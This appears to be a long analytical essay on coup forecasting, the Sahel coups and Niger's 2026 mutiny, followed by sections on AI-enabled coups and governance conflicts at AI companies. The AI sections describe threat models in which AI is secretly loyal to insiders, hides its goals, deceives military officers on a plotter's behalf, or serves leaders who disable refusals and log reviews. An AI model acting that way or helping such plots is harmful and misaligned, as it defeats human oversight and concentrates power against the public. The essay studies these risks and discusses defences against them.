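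Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, put the risk of a coup attempt in the United States at about 2 per cent, ranking it 103rd of 161 countries. They explained that the figure was so high because the United States had higher infant mortality than other developed countries. Infant mortality probably helps such a model because it reflects how well a state functions, but it may be a poor guide to that in the United States.

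A real cause may also predict badly if it appears mostly where the risk is otherwise low. Sudduth's work suggests this happens with purges, which rulers tend to carry out when they feel safe.

Cebotari and colleagues say that their methods do not identify causes. They still conclude that lenders and donors should stay involved in fragile countries, because better policies there are likely to reduce coup risk by especially large amounts. That is a causal claim, and it favours the work of the institution that employed them. By contrast, Gassebner and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Brett Casper that found a higher risk of coups in countries under IMF conditions. Casper argued that the conditions leave a government with less to hand out to its supporters. But membership of an IMF programme failed the extreme bounds test, so neither view has firm support.

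### Forecasts published in advance

Forecasters face a harder test when they publish before the event. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) published such forecasts in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, for a project funded by the Central Intelligence Agency. Their forecasts covered any removal of a leader in breach of a country's rules or conventions, including successful coups, revolts and resignations forced by protest. Only 35 per cent of the 45 cases in their data were classic military coups.

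Their models first estimated whether a country was at risk, using slow-moving conditions such as wealth. For those that were, the models then estimated how soon a leader might fall, using monthly reports of protests and of conflict inside the government. In tests on past data, the combined model caught only about a quarter of the leadership changes, and about half of its alarms came within six months of one.

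The forecast for April to September 2014 ranked Ukraine first, at 28 per cent, and Thailand fifth, at 6 per cent. A Thai court removed the prime minister on 7 May, the day before Beger and colleagues delivered their report, and the army seized power two weeks later. Fifth out of about 168 countries is a good ranking, but few governments would change their plans because of a 6 per cent risk.

Ward and Beger's forecast for 2017 had the same limitation. It covered only coup attempts, and the country with the highest risk was Burundi, at 12 per cent. They expected about five attempts worldwide but thought this was probably too many, because their models were trained on data from decades when coups were more common. They also checked what the models would have predicted for earlier years. Turkey did not stand out in 2015 but rose to 26th for 2016, the year of its failed coup.

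The political scientist Curtis Bell, who had also studied coups against democracies, created CoupCast, a forecast updated monthly, at the non-profit One Earth Future. The Economist's *How to predict a coup* described it as perhaps the most rigorous forecast of sudden regime change. CoupCast's published estimates ended in August 2021, shortly before the coups in Guinea and Sudan. The project moved to a university that December, and Powell, who now directs it, planned to relaunch it in spring 2025.

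The LSE students suggest looking for sudden changes by comparing each country with its own past. They use a z-score, which is the difference between a country's current risk and its usual risk, divided by how much its risk normally varies. Haiti's estimated risk in 2024 was only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its z-score was 1.57, and by the students' count a coup followed within weeks. Haiti is weak evidence for the method because it is a single success chosen afterwards. If risk scores followed a normal distribution, about 6 per cent would be at least that far above average, so around nine of the 150 countries would have a z-score that high every year.

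Human forecasters can react to news faster than a model that uses annual data, but they find timing difficult too. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* asked 95 people to estimate the chance of at least one such coup within six months. Their final combined forecast was 28 per cent, and then soldiers took power in Madagascar. This does not prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 28 per cent chance should sometimes happen. But the forecast covered the whole continent, so President Rajoelina could not have learned from it that he was in danger.

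Madagascar's coup came 19 days after the first protests. A model that relies on the previous year's data could have identified the country as fragile, but it could not have included the protests or the soldiers' decision to join them. The IMF team left out such triggers because it considered them close to random. Better data might help with public events such as protests, but it would help less with private decisions, because plotters try to hide them and a government that learns of a plot will usually try to stop it.

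## 2020 to 2026: the Sahel coups and whether coups spread

The wave of coups that the IMF team tried to explain began in Mali in August 2020. Most of the coups took place in or near the Sahel, the dry belt of Africa south of the Sahara, and soldiers in the region were still rebelling in 2026. In early 2022 Ghana's president, Nana Akufo-Addo, warned other West African leaders of a "contagion" of coups, meaning that each coup made coups in other countries more likely. Singh (2022) rejects this in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*. He thinks several countries that were already prone to coups happened to have them at about the same time.

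### The coups since 2020

| Date | Country | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Mali | Colonels under Assimi Goïta forced out President Keïta | Success |
| March 2021 | Niger | Air force soldiers attacked the palace two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration | Failure |
| April 2021 | Chad | A military council installed Mahamat Déby after his father's death | Success (disputed) |
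| May 2021 | Mali | Goïta removed the interim president | Success |
| September 2021 | Guinea | Special forces under Mamady Doumbouya captured President Alpha Condé | Success |
| September 2021 | Sudan | Soldiers tried to overthrow the transitional government | Failure |
| October 2021 | Sudan | The army dissolved that government | Success |
| January 2022 | Burkina Faso | Paul-Henri Damiba deposed President Kaboré | Success |
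| February 2022 | Guinea-Bissau | Gunmen attacked the government | Failure |
| September 2022 | Burkina Faso | Ibrahim Traoré deposed Damiba | Success |
| November 2022 | São Tomé and Príncipe | A small group attacked the army's headquarters | Failure |
| July 2023 | Niger | The presidential guard detained President Bazoum | Success |
| August 2023 | Gabon | The Republican Guard's commander took power | Success |
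| October 2025 | Madagascar | An army unit joined protesters and took power | Success |
| November 2025 | Guinea-Bissau | Officers removed President Embaló | Success (disputed) |
| December 2025 | Benin | Mutineers attacked the president's residence | Failure |
| August 2026 | Niger | Soldiers attacked the palace and seized an air base | Failure |

The table lists 11 successful coups in nine countries. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* and Dersso and Shewadeg's *Coup d'état continues to surge* (2025) give the same total.

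Chad is hard to classify because President Idriss Déby had already died of battlefield injuries when the soldiers took over. The constitution made the head of the National Assembly interim president, but the military council installed Déby's son instead. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* classes this as a successful coup. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023), which Powell co-wrote, calls it an "unconstitutional transition", although its total of four successful African coups in 2021 seems to include Chad. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the takeover counts as a coup only if the head of the assembly became the sitting executive when Déby died.

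In Guinea-Bissau, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main opponent both claimed victory in the election of 23 November 2025. Days later, officers removed Embaló and in effect annulled the vote. Dersso and Shewadeg say that Embaló arranged the coup himself to avoid defeat. If so, Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude it as a self-coup, although an unusual one because Embaló lost his office.

Researchers also disagree about which countries had failed attempts. Cebotari and colleagues include the Central African Republic in this wave, while Chin and Kirkpatrick record no attempt there.

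### Niger in July 2023

Mohamed Bazoum took office in 2021, in Niger's first transfer of power between elected presidents. On 26 July 2023 his presidential guard detained him. The next day the army's high command said it would support the guard to avoid fighting between Nigerien forces. Geddes and Singh would expect that choice. The guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, became the country's ruler.

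Tiani said he had acted because Bazoum was failing to contain the jihadist insurgency. Cebotari and colleagues mention speculation that Tiani acted because Bazoum was planning to dismiss him, retire five army generals, or both. Nobody has proved this, but it would explain the timing better than the insurgency, which had already lasted for years.

Niger had several of the structural predictors. It was one of the world's poorest countries, its democracy was new, and it had had a successful coup in 2010 and a failed one in 2021. But all this was also true in 2022, when no coup took place. Recession, another common predictor, was absent, since the economy had grown by more than 10 per cent in 2022. Countries with American troops have generally had fewer coups, but Niger had one despite hosting the largest US military contingent in the region.

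### The mutiny of August 2026

Three years later, some of Tiani's own soldiers rebelled. Shortly after midnight on 29 August 2026, gunfire broke out at the international airport in the capital, Niamey. The mutineers seized the air base there, which also housed the headquarters of Africa Corps, Russia's paramilitary force in the country. According to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), some of the mutineers had come from areas in the south and west where jihadist attacks were worst.

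Mutineers also tried to enter the presidential palace, but the presidential guard drove them back (Ehigiator, 2026, *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace*). State television went off the air for just over an hour. The mutineers held out at the air base until Africa Corps intervened with ground and air support. By evening, state television was showing dozens of captured soldiers.

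Russia's ambassador gave Africa Corps much of the credit, a claim that served Moscow's interests. According to the reports, the guard alone saved the palace. But the mutineers outnumbered the guards sent to retake the base and were trying to win over troops outside the capital. If the mutineers had held out longer, other units might have joined them.

New Vision's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026) notes that the mutineers never made a public statement, so the accounts of their motives come from analysts and diplomats. Those accounts are plausible. About a week before the mutiny, an attack in the south had reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers. In 2025, a garrison at Termit mutinied over poor living conditions and shortages, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military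 Rulers* (2026) describes the Termit mutiny as a sign of a growing gap between front-line soldiers and the junta. Tiani had also extended his rule until at least 2030 and promoted officers with personal ties to him.

| | July 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent coups | 2010, and a failed attempt in 2021 | 2023 |
| Type of government | New democracy | Junta with increasingly personal rule |
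| Shared grievance | Losses to jihadists | Heavier losses, poor supplies |
| Personal grievance | Reported plan to dismiss Tiani | None known |
| Leaders | The guard's commander | Young soldiers from the front |
| Presidential guard | Carried out the coup | Defended the ruler |
| Foreign troops in the country | Did not intervene | Helped the ruler |

The structural predictors and the shared grievance were present both times, so they cannot explain why one coup succeeded and the other failed. Research on rank and rival forces fits the outcomes better. The general who led the 2023 coup commanded the unit that should have stopped him, while the low-ranking soldiers in 2026 had to fight that unit. They also never claimed victory to the rest of the army, a step Singh considers essential.

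Their silence also makes the event hard to classify. The defence minister spoke only of soldiers who had broken military regulations. allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026) reports that Russia called it an attempted coup, and that the alliance of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso condemned it as an attempted takeover. According to allAfrica's *Des dizaines d'arrestations parmi les soldats mutinés, retour au calme à Niamey* (2026), the rebels tried to capture the palace and national television, which suggests they wanted power. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) also says the mutiny was much more than a barracks protest, but finds too little public evidence of an organised plan to take over.

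Powell and Thyne provisionally listed it as a coup attempt and promised to record the outcome within a week. It probably was a coup attempt, because the attack was on the palace. If so, it failed, since Tiani stayed in power.

### The case for contagion

Li and Thompson (1975), in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis*, used data from 1946 to 1970 to test whether coups spread. If coups occur independently and at a steady rate, the number per year should follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of four coups a year, for example, about 5 per cent of years would have eight or more. Contagion would produce more years with many coups and more with few or none. Li and Thompson found this pattern in some regions, and also found that the number of coups in a region was related to the number there in earlier years.

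A shared change in conditions could produce the same patterns. If a recession raises the risk of a coup in every country, there will be more coups that year even if none influences another. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) make this criticism in *Are Coups Really Contagious?* and add that Li and Thompson used no control variables. Because Li and Thompson counted coups by region, they also could not separate the effect of a neighbour's coup from that of a country's own previous coup.

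Cebotari and colleagues at the IMF found that a coup followed another in an adjacent country within five years in 65.4 per cent of cases, and within two years in 45.7 per cent. They say this could reflect spillovers, shared problems or both.

These percentages mean little without knowing how often countries that did not have a coup had neighbours that did. Suppose a country has five neighbours, each with an independent coup risk of 4 per cent a year. The chance that at least one had a coup in the past five years is:

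1 − 0.96²⁵ = 64%

This is almost exactly the IMF's figure, although no coup in the example influences any other. Over two years, the same calculation gives 34 per cent, which is lower than the IMF's 45.7 per cent. But many coups happened in regions and decades with a higher risk, and an annual risk of 6 per cent would give 46 per cent. Niger and Mali each have seven neighbours, which raises the chance further.

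Shared shocks can make neighbours' coups look even more closely connected. Suppose two neighbours each have a 2 per cent risk of a coup in ordinary years and a 20 per cent risk in bad years. Bad years come one year in five and affect both countries at once. In a year when the first country has a coup, the second's risk is about 15 per cent, because it is probably a bad year. In a year when the first has no coup, the second's risk is about 5 per cent. The first country's coup therefore appears to triple the second's risk, even though it has no effect on it.

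### A test with over a million models

To separate contagion from such coincidences, Miller and colleagues controlled for each region's usual level of coups and for changes over time. They used extreme bounds analysis, as Gassebner and colleagues had, and counted foreign coups over the previous one, two, five or ten years. They also tested seven ways countries might influence one another, including shared borders, alliances, trade and language.

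Only 2.1 per cent of nearly 1.2 million models showed a statistically significant positive effect, no more than one would expect by chance. The average effect among countries in the same region was slightly negative. Models that weighted countries by their trade were a partial exception, with about one in six showing a significant positive effect. The same method showed that protests, strikes and transitions to democracy often spread, so it can detect contagion in at least some kinds of event.

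Miller and colleagues think coups differ from protests because officers already know how to use force and can usually plan in small groups. Officers care most about whether their own colleagues will join, and a coup abroad reveals little about that. West African officers who had plotted coups told Singh in interviews that foreign coups had not affected their calculations. They may not have wanted to admit copying anyone. But the countries in the recent wave had already had so many coups of their own that plotters hardly needed foreign examples.

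Historical accounts sometimes give foreign coups more importance. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes Ruth First's view that if anything made Ghana's 1966 coup inevitable, it was the coup in Nigeria a month earlier. Nigeria's example may have encouraged the Ghanaian plotters, but Nkrumah had dismissed his top generals and built up a rival guard well before the Nigerian coup.

### Why contagion could still be real

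Most tests for contagion cover three years or less after the first coup, which Powell and Ben Hammou think is too short. In Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious*, they give the example of the Free Officers, who overthrew Egypt's king in 1952. Officers probably inspired by them took power in Iraq six years later, in Yemen after ten years and in Libya after 17. Powell and Ben Hammou argue that plotters waited until Nasser's success made a coup look more rewarding.

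This objection applies less to Miller and colleagues, whose longest period, ten years, covers the Iraqi coup. But over a period that long, almost every country in a coup-prone region will have had a coup nearby, which leaves few countries without one for comparison.

Rulers can also learn from foreign coups. On the day of Gabon's coup in 2023, Rwanda's president retired 12 generals and many other officers, and the next day Cameroon's president reshuffled senior defence officials. After Mugabe's fall in Zimbabwe in 2017, Uganda's president promised soldiers a pay rise. The Foreign Policy Research Institute uses these examples to argue that coups may be contagious, but that they rarely spread because rulers contain them.

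If a foreign coup raised the yearly risk from 4 to 6 per cent by encouraging plotters, and the ruler's precautions then cut it by a third, the risk would return to 4 per cent. A statistical test would show no effect, even though the foreign coup had influenced both the plotters and the ruler. Miller and colleagues checked for one such precaution and found that governments did divide their armed forces somewhat more after coups in their region. But they still found no contagion among countries that had not recently changed how their forces were divided. Other precautions could still hide contagion, because rulers can also raise pay, dismiss officers or watch them more closely.

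Coup lists also miss many plots that fail before an open attempt. In Jordan and Saudi Arabia, officers inspired by Egypt plotted coups that the authorities stopped. A list of open attempts would show no contagion there, even though the idea had spread. The evidence is therefore strong against a large, rapid effect on open attempts, but weaker against an effect on how many people start to plot. Miller and colleagues' data end in 2010, so they cannot rule out contagion in the recent wave.

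### Jihadist violence, France, Russia and weak sanctions

Poverty and a history of coups help explain which countries were vulnerable, but they had hardly changed by 2020, so they don't explain the timing. Coincidence is not a convincing explanation either. Singh counts six successful coups in about a year to February 2022, compared with an average of two a year from 2015 to 2020. At a steady rate of two a year, only about one year in 60 would have six or more coups. Singh was writing about that year because it was unusual, which makes the figure weaker evidence, but successful coups continued in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Risk probably rose in several countries at once, even if the coups did not cause one another.

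Jihadist violence is the best candidate for a shared cause of the coups in the central Sahel. The insurgency spread from Mali into Burkina Faso and Niger, putting neighbouring armies under similar pressure. The spread of the war could therefore look like coups spreading from one country to another. In Burkina Faso, soldiers' anger over poor training and equipment was central to the January 2022 coup.

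Insurgent violence does not explain the whole wave, because Guinea and Guinea-Bissau had no insurgency. Singh says the leaders of the 2021 coups in Chad, Mali and Sudan already belonged to the power structure and wanted to preserve it. He also points out that insurgent violence peaked in 2015 with at least 10,000 deaths, while the Sahel had only one coup attempt between 2015 and 2020. That death toll probably includes Boko Haram's war, fought mostly in Nigeria, so it is weaker evidence about Mali or Burkina Faso. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* concludes, reasonably, that insurgencies may have helped cause coups in West Africa but not elsewhere.

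Military rule has not ended the violence. In allAfrica's article on the failed coup, Ben Hammou describes a feedback loop in which juntas centralise power but fail to improve security, and front-line soldiers turn against them. This would explain Burkina Faso's second coup of 2022 and Niger's mutiny. It would also mean that one coup could follow another because the same war caused both, rather than because the first set an example.

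Anger at France helped juntas win support, especially in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, but there is less evidence that it caused their coups. It cannot explain the coups in Sudan or Guinea-Bissau, which were never French colonies, and Chad's military council kept a family allied with France in power. The popularity of the new juntas might still encourage officers elsewhere. In Benin, support for army rule rose from less than 11 per cent in a survey round that ended in 2013 to about a third by 2025, according to Ben Hammou and Powell. But people in Benin may have been reacting more to their own government than to the juntas in neighbouring countries.

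Russia's role is clearer after coups than before them. Its Wagner mercenaries praised Niger's new rulers in 2023, and Moscow warned ECOWAS not to attack. An officer planning to overthrow a pro-Western government might therefore expect Russian protection if he succeeded, which could encourage him to try. But plotters against a junta that already has Russian troops have to face those troops too, as Niger's mutineers discovered, so Russian support could also help defeat later coups.

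Weak sanctions could affect many countries at once. The African Union did not immediately suspend Zimbabwe in 2017 or Sudan in April 2019, and it did not suspend Chad at all in 2021. Coup leaders in Chad and Gabon later won elections, although the African Union's rules bar coup leaders from running. But it suspended Mali, Guinea, Sudan and Burkina Faso in 2021 and early 2022, a record number for such a short period. Singh thinks the larger problem is that suspension does little harm to most members.

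Foreign responses also make it hard to separate contagion from shared causes. Miller and colleagues treat the international reaction to coups as part of the environment all countries share. But if the mild response to Chad's takeover encouraged officers in Guinea, Chad's coup made Guinea's more likely. A better test would compare how often coups occur after a neighbour's junta has gone unpunished with how often they occur after one has been punished.

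## 2025 and 2026: the argument that AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

The mutineers who seized an air base in Niger in August 2026 lost because the presidential guard and Russian troops fought them and the rest of the army did not join in. Plotters have always needed other people to fight for them, stand aside or keep the government running, and any of those people can refuse. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace those people, allowing a handful of plotters, or even one, to take over a country.

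### Why it matters that accomplices can refuse

Soldiers, civil servants and workers have some power over a ruler because he cannot do their jobs himself. That power limits him after a coup as well as during one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country.

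Each accomplice is also someone who might give the plot away. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is:

0.95²⁰ = 36%

If AI could do the work of 17 of the 20 accomplices, the chance that none of the other three reports the plot would be 86 per cent.

The AI systems might refuse too, but probably not independently, because copies of one model tend to respond to the same order in the same way. The plotters would therefore face something closer to one chance of refusal than to 17. Using a model that reliably obeyed would remove most of the checks at once, although a model that reliably refused could stop a plot that many people would have joined.

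Davidson suggests that the plotters might need only 10 per cent of AI systems to obey them if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This follows from Singh's view of coups as coordination games, in which a small force can win if nobody acts against it.

The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought said in April 2025 that existing systems fell far short of this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument about rulers already in power, who could use automated soldiers and police to suppress uprisings.

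### Loyalty and access

Davidson and his colleagues identify three conditions that would make such a takeover more likely. One is AI that openly obeys a particular leader. A company might train its AI engineers to follow any lawful instruction from management, or an army might buy robots that obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority if they conflict.

Neither decision would have to be part of a plot. The head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, and it is hard to specify in advance what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. In a war, an army might start using the robots before anyone had answered that question.

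Another condition is secret loyalty, in which AI appears to serve a company or government but works for someone else. The Forethought researchers think senior executives of AI companies are most likely to arrange this. Other researchers have shown in experiments that a model can hide its goals, but in 2025 it would have been very difficult to give a leading model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. That could become easier if fewer people take part in developing AI, but methods of detection may also improve, and it is unclear which effect will be larger.

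The remaining condition is exclusive access to the most capable systems. AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and some employees can use versions with fewer safety restrictions than the public gets. As models become more dangerous, companies have good reason to restrict access further, to keep them from terrorists. But a chief executive or senior official may be able to demand an exemption, which could leave a few leaders with abilities nobody else has. Those leaders would also find it easier to hide a model's secret loyalty from auditors with weaker AI.

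### How much work AI already does at AI companies

AI has already taken over much of the work of writing software. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code going into the company's production codebase by the middle of 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders estimated that the share was above 90 per cent including scripts and experimental code. The company also said that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help, but warned that this could happen before most institutions are ready.

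When AI writes most of the code, people can still direct the work by deciding what a program should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

That finding is only partly reassuring, because the leader of a plot also decides what to do and relies on others to carry it out. The people giving the instructions could still notice and object to a suspicious change, but the finding does not show how many of them a project needs. By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It is doubtful that useful work grew as much, but if it did, 13 engineers could do what once took 100, even with a person steering every change, and a plotter would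 have far fewer people to persuade or deceive.

The premises about armed force are much further from being true. A company whose AI writes nearly all its code still has no armed force that could occupy a presidential palace. Forethought's most alarming scenarios require armies to have replaced many of their soldiers with fully autonomous machines.

### Three events that people might call a coup

In a fight for control of an AI company, directors, executives, investors or staff try to overrule or remove one another. Political scientists would not call this a coup, because no government falls. A court can usually settle who is in charge, but the outcome still matters to the state because the winners control the company's AI.

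Company insiders could also act against a state. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up a company that dominates both AI and robotics, and the chief executive uses the company's robots to overthrow the government. Powell and Thyne's definition would not count this as a coup if the executive acted alone, although most people would call it one. The definition requires the perpetrators to come from the military or from other elites within the state. If the same person headed a government AI project, the same plan with the same technology would probably count.

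Officials could instead use AI to escape the legal limits on their own power. A president might use it to watch opponents, look for legal loopholes and replace civil servants who would refuse an unlawful order. This is closest to a self-coup, because the president already holds office and attacks the courts, legislature or elections that constrain him.

Davidson told AXRP that established democracies have been fairly safe from military coups but less safe from leaders who gradually remove the checks on their power. His main examples were Venezuela and Hungary. Such leaders have needed supporters who believe in a cause, which limits how openly the leaders can grab power. If AI carried out their policies, these leaders would have less need to keep a coalition together.

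The usual coup statistics say little about this danger, because most of them leave self-coups out. The Cline Center's list is an exception.

### How often self-coups succeed

Researchers who compile lists of self-coups disagree about what belongs on them. Goldsmith's (2024) criteria in *Power Grabs from the Top* require a sudden and illegitimate move by a sitting leader to keep or extend power. Using eight datasets and his own research, he confirmed 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Another 90 candidates did not fully meet his criteria.

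Zhu's *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024) counts only 83 cases between 1945 and 2023. It includes only leaders who stayed, or tried to stay, beyond their original term, so it leaves out those who seized new powers without extending their time in office. It does include some who used legal means, such as Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who gained the right to run for a second term, served it and left.

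In Asia Times in December 2024, John Chin and Joe Wright, who helped build the Colpus dataset, counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the previous ten years. They exclude term extensions that the legislature and the courts have approved.

Despite these differences, both lists that give success rates suggest that self-coups succeed much more often than ordinary coups. In Zhu's data, 64 of the 83 attempts (77 per cent) succeeded. Chin and Wright put the rate above four in five for elected leaders, compared with about half for ordinary coups. A sitting leader already has influence over public money, the courts and the security forces, and can often move slowly and with some appearance of legality.

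The real gap is probably smaller. When a leader moved gradually, Zhu dated the attempt from a decisive event such as the passage of a constitutional amendment. The list may therefore omit leaders who tested the idea and gave up earlier, which would inflate the success rate. The rate also varies with the method. All ten attempts to remove term limits succeeded, but leaders who refused to accept an election defeat usually failed.

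Zhu found that 30 of the 83 self-coup attempts, or 36 per cent, took place in democracies, all but one of them presidential systems, compared with 20 per cent of ordinary coups. Zhu also found that countries' democracy scores typically recovered within two years of an ordinary coup but stayed lower after a self-coup.

Foreign aid may not help bring about competitive elections after a self-coup, as it did after the coups that Goemans and Marinov studied. Goldsmith found that more aid was associated with a lower chance of such elections after a self-coup. One possible reason is that donors are less willing to threaten a president they already deal with, in which case their money helps him stay in power.

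### South Korea in 2024

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and soldiers tried to enter the National Assembly. All 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and he lifted it within hours. The Constitutional Court confirmed his removal from office the following April.

OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) reports that the military balked at using force. The political scientist Kang Won-taek attributes this partly to the memory of May 1980, when soldiers killed protesters in Gwangju. According to the research institute GIGA, scholars agree that a self-coup needs at least tacit support from the security forces. Chin and Wright find that when self-coups fail, it is usually because military and party leaders desert the president.

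This is the best evidence for Forethought's argument, although it comes from events in which AI played no part. If self-coups usually fail because soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate, replacing them with obedient machines would remove the main obstacle. Robots that obeyed Yoon might have kept members out of the assembly. He would still have lacked votes there, but he might not have needed them if he could close the assembly.

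### What could still stop a takeover

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one must explain why the available ways of correcting the problem would fail. The most obvious safeguard against an AI-assisted seizure of power is that armies and police forces still hold most of the physical force.

The Forethought researchers accept that building a private army today takes many people and a long time, and would be noticed. But they argue that military competition will push countries to adopt autonomous weapons, and that AI able to run factories could make weapons production faster and easier to hide. They add that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

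These replies describe a possible future, so for now the objection applies strongly to company insiders acting alone. It applies less to a head of state, who already commands the armed forces and only needs them to be willing to break the law.

Rival developers are another obstacle. If several companies have similar systems, none of them has a decisive advantage, and each has reason to expose a competitor's plot. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but expects the number of leading projects to fall as costs rise or if a government merges them.

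A small lead could also become a large one if AI speeds up AI research. If progress became ten times as fast, a company three months ahead would have a lead equal to 30 months at the old pace. Rivals with weaker systems could still raise the alarm, but they offer less protection against a president who can demand access to all of their models.

AI might also refuse to help. Forethought recommends training it to obey the law and to reject attempts to give other systems secret loyalties. But much of the work involved in a coup looks innocent when split into small tasks. Lobbying is legal, for example, and people who defend computer systems look for the same weaknesses as people who attack them. Forethought therefore also wants companies to log how insiders use AI and review the logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. A leader with enough authority could try to switch off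 both the refusals and the reviews, but would then have to explain why or find employees willing to do it quietly.

Governments could also use AI to defend against coups by finding and repairing weaknesses in military computers, and auditors could use it to search for hidden loyalties. These defences work only if the defenders get capable systems before the plotters act and do not all depend on the same one. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers take advice from one AI system, and plotters who have gained control of it use it to tell those officers that the coup has already succeeded.

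To prevent this, the researchers want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, and companies to share their best systems with legislatures and outside auditors. They think such measures could make the risk very low. But presidents and chief executives would have to approve many of them, giving up some of their own power. The researchers argue that leaders who do not yet know who will be able to seize power have reason to agree that nobody should be able to. This argument will be less persuasive to a leader who already expects to have that opportunity.

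## Warning signs inside AI developers: grievances, dismissals and control at the top

If AI could do the work of a plotter's accomplices, the people who run or work at AI companies would be best placed to use it that way. Many of the conditions that precede coups have counterparts in these companies, where engineers have grievances, boards dismiss executives and founders cling to power. But such a condition is a useful warning sign only if it affects AI insiders for the same reason it affects military officers.

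Most coup research is about who will try to overthrow a leader. The equivalent in a company is a fight over who runs it. The greater danger is that someone inside uses the company's AI against a state. Nobody is known to have tried this, so the evidence has to come from disputes within companies.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the chief scientist. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples.

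Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. Microsoft, the largest investor, then offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

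The directors used a power that the company's rules gave them, and no government fell, though people often call this a coup. The employees also acted lawfully, because anyone may threaten to resign. A law firm later reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but had not expected to destabilise the company.

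OpenAI's directors had legal authority over the company but could not run it without its staff. Needing other people normally limits a leader's power, but OpenAI's staff used their bargaining power to reinstate the chief executive whom the board was supposed to oversee. A company that needs its employees is therefore not necessarily safer from a powerful chief executive.

The letter also solved a coordination problem, since one engineer threatening to resign alone would have achieved little. Microsoft's offer made leaving less risky, and each new signature showed the remaining employees that their colleagues would go too. As in Singh's account of coups, people had reason to join the side they expected to win, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of loyalty to Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that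 valued the company at about $86 billion.

Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Sudduth found that dictators purge rivals when those rivals are temporarily weak, and the directors seem to have reasoned similarly. But Altman was weak only on the board, and his support came mainly from staff and investors, whom the directors had not prepared for his removal.

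### Shared grievances

When the government threatens an army's budget, status or autonomy, many officers share a complaint, which makes them easier for a plotter to recruit. Researchers who work on AI safety have had complaints of this kind. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of very capable AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had struggled to get enough computing power.

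Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 were about how the companies were run as a whole. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*).

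David Robinson left OpenAI after leading the work on the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company rushed from one launch to the next without taking enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he also argued OpenAI's method of releasing products and then fixing their faults was bound to produce periodic failures, and that these were growing as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

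All three had serious complaints and resigned. A soldier who walks out may face a court martial, while an engineer can usually find another well-paid job. In the payoff formula, an officer who can leave a post worth −5 for a job worth 0 needs a two-thirds chance of success, instead of one half, for a coup to be worthwhile.

Leaving can cost employees money, though. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the demand after journalists reported it.

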